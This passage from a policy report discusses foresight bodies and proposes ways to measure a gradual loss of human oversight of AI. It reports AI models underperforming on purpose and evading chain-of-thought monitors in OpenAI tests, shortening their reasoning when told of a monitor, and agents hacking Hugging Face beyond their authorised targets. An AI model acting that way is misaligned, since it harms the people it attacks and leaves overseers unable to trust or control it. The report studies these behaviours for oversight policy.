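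David Wilson, the Clerk of the House and the New Zealand parliament's chief adviser on procedure, objected that committees would lose a tool for scrutiny. Almost every committee used to receive a briefing in its own field. He agreed that coordination should improve, but suggested that the Prime Minister's department could coordinate the briefings while the other departments kept writing them.

According to New Zealand Parliament (2025), 68 of 94 submitters opposed the bill, and some of them worried that the public service would lose its long-term focus. Most submissions were about the removal of diversity provisions, so the count is not a measure of support for the briefings. Departments had completed only one round of briefings when the committee heard this evidence, so neither side could show whether they had changed any decisions. A single briefing may be more likely to reach the Prime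 Minister, but it can cover far fewer threats. If it omits antibiotic resistance, the health and agriculture departments no longer have a duty to write about it themselves.

According to Inside Government (2026), a separate law that year removed the New Zealand Treasury's duty to report on wellbeing but required it to describe specific risks to the public finances in more detail. Parliament thus strengthened warnings about the budget while reducing broader ones.

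### Commissioners for future generations

A 2015 Welsh law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. It also created a commissioner for future generations, who can review how a body makes decisions and recommend changes. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to meet the same goal, and it must publish its response. This duty to act or explain is triggered by the commissioner's judgement rather than a measured threshold.

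In 2019 the Welsh First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected a new motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. The commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed it, although a planning inspector had recommended it. Drakeford gave the cost and the environmental damage as his reasons, and campaigners had fought the road for years, but supporters of the law often cite the decision as evidence of its influence. The same year, a judge considering a school closure found the law's duties too general for individuals to enforce in court. The commissioner therefore depends mostly on persuasion and publicity.

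Israel's parliament gave its commissioner stronger powers in 2001. Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge, could demand information from ministries and ask for time to comment on bills, which let him delay legislation. Members of parliament complained about the cost and the interference. They appointed no successor when his term ended in 2006, and later repealed the law. The Hungarian parliament elected Sándor Fülöp in 2008 as an independent commissioner who could investigate complaints and seek to have environmentally harmful decisions suspended. In 2012, under a new constitution, the office became a deputy post within the general ombudsman's office, and the deputy must now rely on the ombudsman to use most of the old powers.

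The United States closed a foresight body faster and more openly. The Strategic Futures Group wrote *Global Trends*, a public report on long-term dangers that the American intelligence community published every four years. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that she was eliminating the group. The *Fact Sheet* from her office (ODNI) accused the group of pushing a partisan agenda, claimed that the draft of the 2025 report broke professional standards, and objected that the draft's agenda conflicted with the President's national security priorities.

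Poor analysis would be a good reason to reject a report, but conflict with current priorities isn't, because a warning body that never conflicts with them has little to add. Outsiders can't judge whether the Global Trends draft failed to meet standards without seeing it. Former officials quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* thought the problem was the draft's treatment of climate change, and Jake Sullivan, the previous national security adviser, denied that the reports had a political agenda. The group that produced the reports would be hard to rebuild, because each edition took months of work before a new administration took office.

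A legal basis makes closing a body slower and more public, though a determined majority can still do it. New Zealand's parliament took ten months to pass its closure bill and heard objections during that time. Gabbard only had to announce a closure. Israel's members of parliament used an easier method and left the post empty.

### Objections to triggers and duties

People can manipulate a trigger by changing the figure it relies on without changing the threat. When English hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours, some left new arrivals waiting in ambulances outside so the clock didn't start. A health secretary close to the resistance threshold might be tempted to change which infections count. An independent agency should therefore produce the figure, and the trigger should include a second indicator, such as deaths, that is hard to manipulate in the same way.

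Companies that would have to pay for missing a threshold can also lobby to weaken it. British carmakers must sell a rising share of electric cars or pay £12,000 for each vehicle over the limit. Primary Ignition's *CCC tells Transport Secretary that weakening the ZEV mandate would likely breach* (2026) reports that the headline target for 2026 was 33%, while electric cars made up 26.6% of sales in the first ten months. The industry lobbied to cut the 2030 target from 80% to as little as 50%, arguing that it was spending billions on unsustainable discounts. The Climate Change Committee replied that the market was growing fast enough for the existing rules, and that weaker rules would probably cause Britain to miss its legal climate targets.

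Lobbying like this suggests that fixed thresholds have an effect, since carmakers would hardly fight one that had none. But a threshold set years earlier can turn out to be wrong, so governments need a way to change it. They can limit abuse of this by reviewing thresholds on fixed dates and publishing the reasons for any change, so that nobody can quietly relax one just before it applies.

One objection to early action is that responding to false alarms wastes money and erodes trust. As with scanning, an inexpensive first step limits the loss, and a trigger can require more only if the indicator keeps rising. This won't work for every threat. Meyer notes that flood protection and vaccination programmes need a minimum scale to be effective. A government facing such a threat has to accept a higher risk of either wasting money or acting too late.

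Critics argue that unelected bodies shouldn't bind elected ones, but none of the British, New Zealand or Welsh arrangements does this, because ministers or public bodies can refuse the advice. In the resistance example, Parliament would choose the threshold, the agency would only measure resistance, and the health secretary could refuse. Opponents can also campaign to repeal the arrangement. The Conservatives and Reform UK, for example, have promised to abandon net zero policies, which they are entitled to do if they win an election.

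The automatic £50 million is harder to defend because the money is released without a new decision by elected politicians. Parliament could vote on the amount and purpose in advance and renew that vote after each election. A new majority that no longer believed in the threat could then cancel the payment, but it would have to do so on the record.

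## Measuring a gradual loss of human oversight of AI

Hospitals report resistant infections, so a government can compare this year's number with last year's and set a threshold for action. There is no comparable number for loss of oversight, which is a decline in people's ability to see, judge, and correct or stop what AI systems do. Like the decline of an institution, it has no individual cases to count. But AI companies and outside researchers now publish figures on parts of it, and some of those figures are changing quickly.

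### The case for a slow loss of control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control without a sudden AI takeover, and without AI systems coordinating to gain power. Most accounts of an AI catastrophe describe a sudden takeover.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, cultures and states currently produce roughly what people want. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But these systems also need people's labour and thinking to work at all. A state that relies on its citizens' taxes, for example, has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

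If AI did most work more cheaply than people, workers would have less influence over employers, and citizens would have less influence over the state. A strike achieves little when the employer can run the business without the strikers, and a state that taxes AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that gained from replacing people could also spend some of the money on changing laws and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more people. Eventually, people might be unable to influence what happens to them or even to secure basic necessities.

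Humans could lose oversight of AI without anyone choosing that outcome. A company that keeps strict human oversight may be slower than its competitors, so each manager has a reason to relax it. People also stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes oversight harder to restore. Meanwhile, the economy could grow and most people could become richer, so the usual measures of success would not show the loss.

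Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing a gradual loss of control would not be enough to stop it, because people would need the state, the economy and public debate to resist, and these are the systems they would be losing control of. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is questionable, because people who are losing their jobs and influence might vote for restrictions, and a financial crash or a serious accident could halt investment.

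The reply is more convincing about the late stages than the early ones. People who have lost their economic power may be unable to interrupt the process, but today people still have votes and jobs. Whether they use them to interrupt it depends partly on whether they can see the loss while it is still small. Kulveit and colleagues want research on estimating the degree of disempowerment, and concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. Oversight is only part of what they fear losing, but it is easier to measure than influence over a whole civilisation.

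### What counts as a loss

A reliable AI system needs less checking than an unreliable one, so less checking doesn't always mean less oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight is needed and how much people achieve. It separates both from oversight capacity, since a company may have enough skilled reviewers and still skip the review to save time.

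According to one analysis of AI companies that use AI in their own research and development, automation could widen or narrow the gap in human oversight. AI systems leave detailed logs, and software can monitor them continuously, which few employees would accept. But AI systems also produce more work for people to check, and researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors.

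Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI companies. A wider set of indicators, which would also suit a ministry or a hospital, could cover five questions:

- How much work do people delegate to AI?
- How much of that work does a person check?
- Can evaluators see what the system is doing?
- Can people reverse its actions?
- Could the institution do without it?

### How much work people delegate

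The best figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code added to the company's products and systems in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This indicator is simple, but it counts a line of routine code as much as a line that determines how a model learns. The share also can't rise much further, so it will soon stop showing change even if people keep delegating more.

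Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is more informative because it measures how people and AI divide the work. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large portions of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

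Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges two weaknesses: the industry has no standard method, and AI systems help rate the work of AI systems. In Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an automated judge overstated the performance of GPT-5.5 about threefold and that of Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times, although it ranked the models in nearly the right order. The error appeared specifically with the newest models, so a similar one in the index could make a trend look steeper than it is. But the judge was assessing the quality of finished projects, and sorting records by who did the work may be easier.

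Outside the AI companies, the trend is less clear, and delegation can fall as well as rise. Anthropic classifies conversations on its Claude.ai website as automated, where the user hands over a task, or augmented, where the user and Claude work on it together. In November 2025 the automated share fell by four percentage points to 45%, while the augmented share rose to 52%. These figures cover only one company's website, whose features changed during the period. They exclude businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software, where a person may never see the exchange.

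People also let AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves, work for longer at a time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* examined millions of interactions, many of them with the company's programming agent, Claude Code. According to a summary by ypyl (2026), *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use*, the time agents worked unattended nearly doubled in three months. Experienced users gave the agents more freedom but also monitored them actively, so longer runs don't necessarily mean less oversight.

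These run times are easy to confuse with the time horizons published by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes in half of its attempts. It describes what people could delegate, which may differ from what they do delegate. In the extract from Anthropic's study on Ftrain, METR's estimate was nearly five hours, while only about one run in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. The two figures aren't comparable because a model may need only minutes for a task that takes a person hours, and in real use people interrupt the model.

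For Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, METR could only say that the time horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks can measure. In Britain, the AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it was doubling in under five months. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the institute warns that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. The institute has measured how fast capabilities are advancing, but people's ability to oversee them is much harder to measure.

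### How much of it a person checks

A person can lose track of AI's work without anyone deciding to reduce oversight. Suppose that an office's AI system produces 100 items a month, such as draft decisions or pieces of code, and its reviewers have time to check 80. Output then doubles every year, while the number of reviewers stays the same:

| Month | AI items | Items checked | Share checked | Items unchecked |
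|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 80% | 20 |
| 6 | 141 | 80 | 57% | 61 |
| 12 | 200 | 80 | 40% | 120 |
| 18 | 283 | 80 | 28% | 203 |
| 24 | 400 | 80 | 20% | 320 |

Suppose reviewers check 80 items a month while an AI system's monthly output grows from 100 items to 400. No rule has changed, and a manager who counts completed reviews would see 80 every month. If 5% of items contain a serious error, and reviewers catch every error in the items they check, the number of undetected errors rises from one a month to 16. A better AI system would help, but its error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.3% to keep the number at one.

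The reviewers might do better than this by checking the riskiest items first, or worse by trying to keep up. If they read all 400 items in the time they used to spend on 80, each item gets a fifth of the attention. The share checked is 100%, so an office that reported only that figure would appear to have improved.

Something like this may be happening in open-source software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines public code from 224 organisations involved in AI. It compares the first quarter of 2024, when its methods detected no AI-written changes, with the period from late 2025 to June 2026. By the end, at least 17% of the proposed changes showed traces of AI use, and the typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code as in 2024.

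People still reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detectable AI involvement, the same share as before, but they made fewer comments per thousand lines. By June 2026 the comment rate had fallen to 46% of its early 2024 level for these changes and to 36% for changes with signs of AI use. Multiplying the growth in code by the fall in the comment rate suggests that reviewers wrote at least as many comments as before, spread over almost three times as much code. This calculation is rough because the two figures don't cover exactly the same changes, but the result is what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of time.

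The review rate was lowest for 42 accounts that submit very large numbers of changes, usually with automation tools. It fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to around 40% among projects that were active throughout. For other AI-assisted changes, the review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower than for the rest, but that gap disappears when each contributor counts equally.

This is the best independent data series on human checking, but comments are an imperfect measure of reviewers' attention. Reviewers may comment less because software now catches simple mistakes, or because they discuss the code elsewhere. Open-source projects may also differ from AI companies' private work. Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder.

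Anthropic's figures show that software now does much of the company's monitoring of AI agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent took it, and a second system looked for problems afterwards. The second system sent about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases went to people.

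Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand were flagged. If the figures cover the same transcripts, there were 50 to 100 million a week, and at most about one in a million reached a person this way. Staff also supervise their own agents, so they look at far more than 50 transcripts. But if 50 is how many transcripts people have time to review, rather than how many are serious, it will stay the same as the number of agents grows, like the 80 reviews in the example.

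Open-source projects are easy to study because reviews leave a public record. A benefits office that used AI to draft decisions would have to publish how many drafts it issued, how many an official compared with the case file, and how often the official changed the result. The last figure would be hard to interpret alone, because a 2% change rate could mean that the system is accurate or that officials are approving drafts without reading them. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand what those systems can and can't do, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that it doesn't clearly specify how much they must understand. A rule about a system's design also doesn't produce a regular count of what officials check.

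### Whether evaluators can see what a system is doing

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers check this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of deception or sabotage. Monitorability is how well a person or program can detect misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with its GPT-6 Astra model, reported that monitorability had decreased since the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage tasks. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying he was "deeply worried" by the trend because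 this kind of monitoring currently has no good substitute.

The main weakness of this evidence is that most of it comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and its other results were encouraging. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

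Falling monitorability makes the number of flags harder to interpret. Suppose two models each misbehave 100 times, and the monitor detects 80 cases with the first model and 40 with the second. The second model gets half as many flags although it behaves no better. Interpreting a count of flags therefore requires an estimate of how many cases the monitor misses. Nothing suggests that detection fell as far between Sol and Astra as in this example, and Astra may well behave better.

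### Whether people can reverse its actions or do without it

Reversal has the weakest data of the five parts. The closest data series is Anthropic's count of decisions its monitor blocks. In August 2026 the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 out of a billion. The count measures prevention rather than reversal, and a lower rate next year could mean safer agents or a less sensitive monitor.

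A better indicator would start from which AI actions people can undo. Staff can restore a deleted file from a backup, for example, but can't recall a leaked password. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies keep a list of the actions AI systems may take with and without human approval. An organisation could mark the irreversible actions on this list and report how many an agent can take without approval. It could also run drills to measure how long staff need to undo a day of an agent's work. The results could be discouraging in AI research, because a flaw that gets into a trained model may be impossible to detect, and removing it may mean training the model again.

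Whether an institution could do without AI depends largely on what its people still know. The best evidence on this comes from experiments rather than data collected regularly. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those who had AI help understood the library less well and were worse at reading code and finding faults, and they weren't much faster on average. Because the participants were learning something new, the experiments can't show how quickly experienced staff lose skills they already have.

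Bodkin and colleagues propose measuring the loss of oversight directly with comprehension audits. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work at short notice, and the people responsible would have to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, the company would pause any release that depended on that work. Nobody has yet tried such an audit at a leading AI company.

The audits would be better at finding a serious problem than at tracking a slow one. If staff don't understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. But to tell reliably that the failure rate had risen from 10% to 20%, an auditor would need about 200 audits before the change and another 200 after it. A company that audited 17 pieces of work each quarter could take years to notice that its staff understood less and less of the work.

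The best existing measure for each part comes with a different problem:

| Part | Best existing measure | Latest value | Maker | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Share of AI R&D that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic | AI helps to rate the work |
| Checking | Human comments per thousand lines of open-source code | 36–46% of the early 2024 rate in June 2026 | Bodkin and colleagues | Comments don't prove attention |
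| Visibility | Monitorability of the chain of thought | Lower in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Mostly from tests that encouraged evasion |
| Reversal | Share of agents' decisions blocked | 1 in 47,000 in August 2026 | Anthropic | Measures prevention, not reversal |
| Doing without AI | Experiments on programmers' skills | Weaker understanding with AI help | Shen and Tamkin | Not repeated over time |

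### Incidents as possible precursor events

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking abilities went beyond the systems they had permission to attack and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's incident report, published in August, shows that the company took about a week to find that its own agents were probably responsible. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training. Anthropic has had incidents too, and Bodkin and colleagues note that recent ones at both companies involved models not yet available to the public.

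The Hugging Face attack would be a precursor event if the process behind it could also cause a larger loss of oversight. One plausible process is that companies give agents difficult goals and more freedom while people watch them less closely. An isolated fault, such as a badly configured test environment, would be less worrying because engineers would need to fix it only once.

The number of agents involved in an incident doesn't show whether human oversight is declining. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, but they worked in the same environment and exchanged messages, so this was one incident rather than 700 independent ones. A rise in the number of incidents wouldn't be enough to show a decline either. If incidents happened at random, averaging two a year, there would still be a 14% chance of four or more in any given year. Companies are also running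 many more agents, so incidents could increase even if each agent became safer.

A rising rate of unauthorised actions per million agent decisions would be better evidence of a trend, if the definition and the monitor stayed the same. The evidence would be stronger still if the behaviour appeared in different models and companies, and returned after engineers had fixed the original fault. A growing delay between unauthorised actions and their discovery would also show that people were losing oversight, even if the actions became no more frequent.

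OpenAI has built a repeatable test based on the incident, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is evidence against the idea that each new model is worse than the last. But developers can train a model to avoid a known mistake, and it may still make a similar one elsewhere. A score of zero is also weaker evidence when there are fewer trials. No failures in 100 independent trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is far too high for agents that make a billion decisions a month.

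### Problems with the data

Most of these figures come from companies that measure themselves and choose what to publish. METR (2026) reviewed the AI R&D section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, and METR criticised its sample size and how its questions were framed.

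Later that year Anthropic gave METR much deeper access, including about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group*, METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI. The estimate is uncertain, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

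METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, so outsiders can't fully check METR's work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The second reason is serious, but it also means that the most useful information about a slow threat may be the hardest to publish. METR doesn't accept payment for its work, though it relies on companies for access and free use of their models.

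Tests also stop measuring progress once models score near the maximum. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research, success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations. A monitoring body then has to switch to a harder test, and it can't tell whether a change in the score comes from the models or from the new questions. It can avoid this problem by giving the same models both tests, but it has to start before the old test reaches its limit.

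A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI, quoted in Gizmodo, found in one evaluation that merely telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately. Test results could therefore improve while people became less able to oversee the system.

One way to measure a gradual loss of oversight is to test the reviewers instead of the model. An office could secretly add 50 known errors to the AI work that its staff check over a month, then repeat the exercise a year later. If the reviewers caught 40 the first time and 25 the second, their detection rate would have fallen from 80% to 50%, a drop too large to put down to chance. The model's awareness of being tested wouldn't affect the result, because the office would write the errors itself. The office would have to remove any planted errors that the reviewers missed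 before the work went out.

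## Giving the task of tracking AI oversight to an institution

An office can test its own reviewers with planted errors, but somebody has to get every office to do it, compare the results and report them to a minister. No British body appears to have that job. Britain's official risk documents cover AI, though mostly as a tool that people misuse.

### What the risk documents cover

The UK Government's Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025 has an entry on AI that covers biased decisions, criminal misuse, disinformation, lost jobs and a possible arms race between countries. The entry mentions that progress in AI could outpace safety measures, but does not describe what would happen if it did.

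Some passages come close to the subject of oversight. The government writes that automation could reduce income tax revenue if fewer people have jobs, and treats this as a budget problem. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the political effect, since a state that depends less on taxpayers has less reason to listen to them. The government also suggests that AI may open some jobs to more people by reducing the skill those jobs require. Staff who lose skills this way would also get worse at checking the AI system's work.

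The July 2026 register has more on AI, but only in connection with cyber attacks. According to Defence Online (2026), the government added seven risks, including attacks on data infrastructure, water companies and police systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the water scenario, in which a malicious attacker causes a company to lose sight and control of its own systems, and recovery could take months. In its guide to the register, the Cabinet Office says AI makes such attacks faster and easier to launch. Neither the guide's account of the new risks nor its list of the most significant ones includes an AI system acting outside human control.

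In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the government's next risk register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister, Dan Jarvis, made no commitment in his reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but said the science department keeps a separate AI risk register that does include them. That register isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether its scenarios include a gradual loss of oversight or only a sudden one.

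A scenario in the public register would help with sudden events such as the attack on Hugging Face, which an official could describe and rate like any other. A slow decline in checking is as hard to place on the matrix as antibiotic resistance, so it belongs in the Chronic Risks Analysis, whose next edition may not appear until 2029.

The United States has no public risk register like Britain's, but a 2022 law requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. RAND, a research organisation, carried out the first assessment in 2024. It covers AI alongside pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change, supervolcanoes and asteroids, and it includes the possibility of AI disempowering people. The 30-year horizon probably made it easier to include that danger, which hardly fits into a five-year window. But the American assessment is even worse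 than the British one for tracking the danger, because the law requires a new report only every ten years.

### Candidates for the job

A body that tracked AI oversight would need a mandate to do so, access to the data, a regular publication schedule and a way to get a response. Several existing bodies have one or two of these.

Britain's AI Security Institute is the obvious first candidate. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. The report has a chapter on loss of control and tracks how well models perform simplified versions of AI research and of copying themselves to other computers. In May 2026 the institute also published work on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. But its expertise is in testing models, and much of the loss described in the previous section would happen among the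 people who are supposed to check them.

The institute also depends on companies' goodwill. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. By October the institute was again getting major American models before their release, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. An indicator is of little use if a company can leave a gap in it at will. Figueiredo's (2026) *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* reports that researchers and lawmakers have called for the institute to have a basis in law. Such a law could give the institute a right to test models. For a slow threat, requiring the institute to publish the same measurements on fixed dates would be just as important.

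The EU has the legal powers that Britain lacks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the most capable general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply, which requires them to assess four risks, including loss of control. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

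A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can also send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then choose whether to investigate. The alert is designed for a particular model that poses an identifiable danger. If thousands of offices each checked AI's work a little less every year, no single model would be responsible and the panel would have little to put in an alert. Much of what companies tell the AI Office is confidential, so the public wouldn't see a trend even if officials did.

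The Dutch data protection authority comes closest to publishing a regular national account of AI in everyday use. It has coordinated the supervision of algorithms in the Netherlands since 2023 and reports on their risks about every six months, including those of companion chatbots and software that claims to recognise emotions. It can fine organisations that break data protection law, but its AI report doesn't oblige a minister to do anything, and it has little access to what happens inside American AI companies.

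Two international bodies summarise research on AI. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February 2026. According to ASIS International, it treats loss of control as a hypothesised risk in which a system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control is expensive or impossible. The United Nations created a panel of 40 scientists in August 2025 to report annually on non-military AI. These bodies can help governments agree on what the evidence shows, but they rely on evidence that others have chosen to publish.

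Parliamentary committees can ask about any subject, but they don't always get a quick answer. The Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre* (2026) includes a letter on frontier AI dated 25 June, and the National Cyber Security Centre (2026) replied three weeks later. Another UK Parliament committee, studying AI and the future of the workforce, asked in July to meet the AI Security Institute. The reply took almost two months and proposed a date when the committee's members would be away.

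| Body | Does its work cover loss of oversight? | Access to company data | Publishes | Power to get a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, mainly through tests of models | Voluntary | Often, with no fixed series on human checking | None |
| EU AI Office | Yes, for the most capable models | Can demand it | No regular series on oversight | Orders and fines |
| EU scientific panel | Yes, if a model poses a concrete risk | Through the AI Office | Alerts when needed | The Commission may investigate |
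| Dutch data protection authority | Partly, through AI's use in society | Limited | About every six months | None through the report |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes, as one risk among many | Mostly published research | About once a year | None |
| UN scientific panel | Possibly, outside the military | Mostly published research | Once a year | None |
| UK parliamentary committees | If members choose it | Letters and hearings | When members choose | The government normally answers a report within two months |

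None of these bodies regularly measures how much AI work people check. A national statistics office might do it better than any of them. Britain's statistics office already asks businesses whether they use AI, publishes on fixed dates and could add questions on how staff review the results. Self-reported answers would be weaker evidence than tests with planted errors, but they would cover far more organisations.

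### How often a body would have to report

The Cabinet Office published its last two registers 18 months apart. Recent estimates suggest that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, that length would have grown about 23-fold between editions (4.5 doublings). The next table shows how much it would grow between reports on different timetables. The last column uses a doubling time of eight months, the AI Security Institute's earlier estimate for cyber tasks.

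| Time between reports | Example | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Quarterly statistics | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | Dutch AI report | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 12 months | UN panel | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 18 months | Last two UK registers | 23-fold | 4.8-fold |
| 48 months | Chronic Risks Analysis, if the next is in mid-2029 | 4,096-fold | 64-fold |

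The 4,096 figure is unreliable as a forecast, because growth this fast rarely continues for four years. But it suggests that a four-year cycle can't keep track of anything changing this quickly. The UK Government had a similar figure available when it chose that cycle. Its AI entry, citing a 2023 review, gives a doubling time of three to four months for the computing power used to train models.

The 23-fold figure assumes a constant doubling time and describes only the length of tasks. If a model can complete a task that takes a skilled person 16 hours, its successor 18 months later could complete one that takes about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. That doesn't make the successor 23 times as dangerous, and people may not delegate 23 times as much to it. The 18-month gap between public editions also overstates how out of date ministers' information is, because departments update the classified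 assessment on a rolling basis. It understates how out of date everyone else's information is. If the evidence is six months old at publication, it is two years old just before the next edition, and task length would have doubled six times in those two years, a 64-fold increase.

Other parts of oversight change much more slowly. They include whether staff could still do the work without AI, how many trained reviewers an organisation employs, whether an official has the authority to switch a system off, and how many suppliers a ministry could use. These depend on recruitment, retirement, contracts and law, so a yearly survey would be frequent enough, provided its questions stayed the same. A sensible timetable would have quarterly figures for capability and delegation, yearly figures for skills and dependence, and immediate reports of serious incidents.

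UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, citing Politico, reports the AI Security Institute's warning that signs of AI systems improving themselves may appear only after the process has begun. A body that waited for clear evidence would then act too late, however often it published. It would have to base its threshold on something that changes earlier, such as the share of AI research that AI systems lead.

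Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the speed of the technology compared with governments keeps her up at night. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the Prime Minister on 29 November and he quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, so delivering a warning doesn't seem to be what slows the British government down.

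### Reasons to create such a body

Companies and academics already measure parts of AI oversight, but they use different definitions and stop or change their data series when they like. A public body could keep the definitions fixed and put the results side by side, so that a minister could see, for example, that delegation to AI was rising while checks on its work were falling.

Nobody in the British government seems to track AI oversight now. A member of parliament asked what mechanisms coordinate preparedness across government for loss of control of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026), then a junior minister in the science department, described the AI Security Institute's research and a consortium distributing up to £27 million for work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). He didn't name a coordinating mechanism. The science department could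 become the lead department for AI oversight, but hospitals, benefits offices and banks each decide how carefully to check AI's work.

Such a body could also correct a bias in what governments notice. In a survey led by MIT researchers and reported by TechTarget, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 categories of AI risk over five years. They gave 18 categories more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if current trends continue. Five stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed better safeguards. Two of these five, the centralisation of power and the combined category of inequality and unemployment, are likely to develop slowly. According to TechTarget, policymakers respond mostly to security risks because these fit existing rules and are easier to assign to somebody. The cyber attacks in the 2026 register fit that description.

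The percentages need more caution than the ranking. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The categories overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but it would still be startling. The definition of catastrophe may partly explain this, because an event qualifies if it kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output. A minister who heard only that experts expect catastrophe could easily picture a million deaths when many of the experts had a $100 billion loss in mind.

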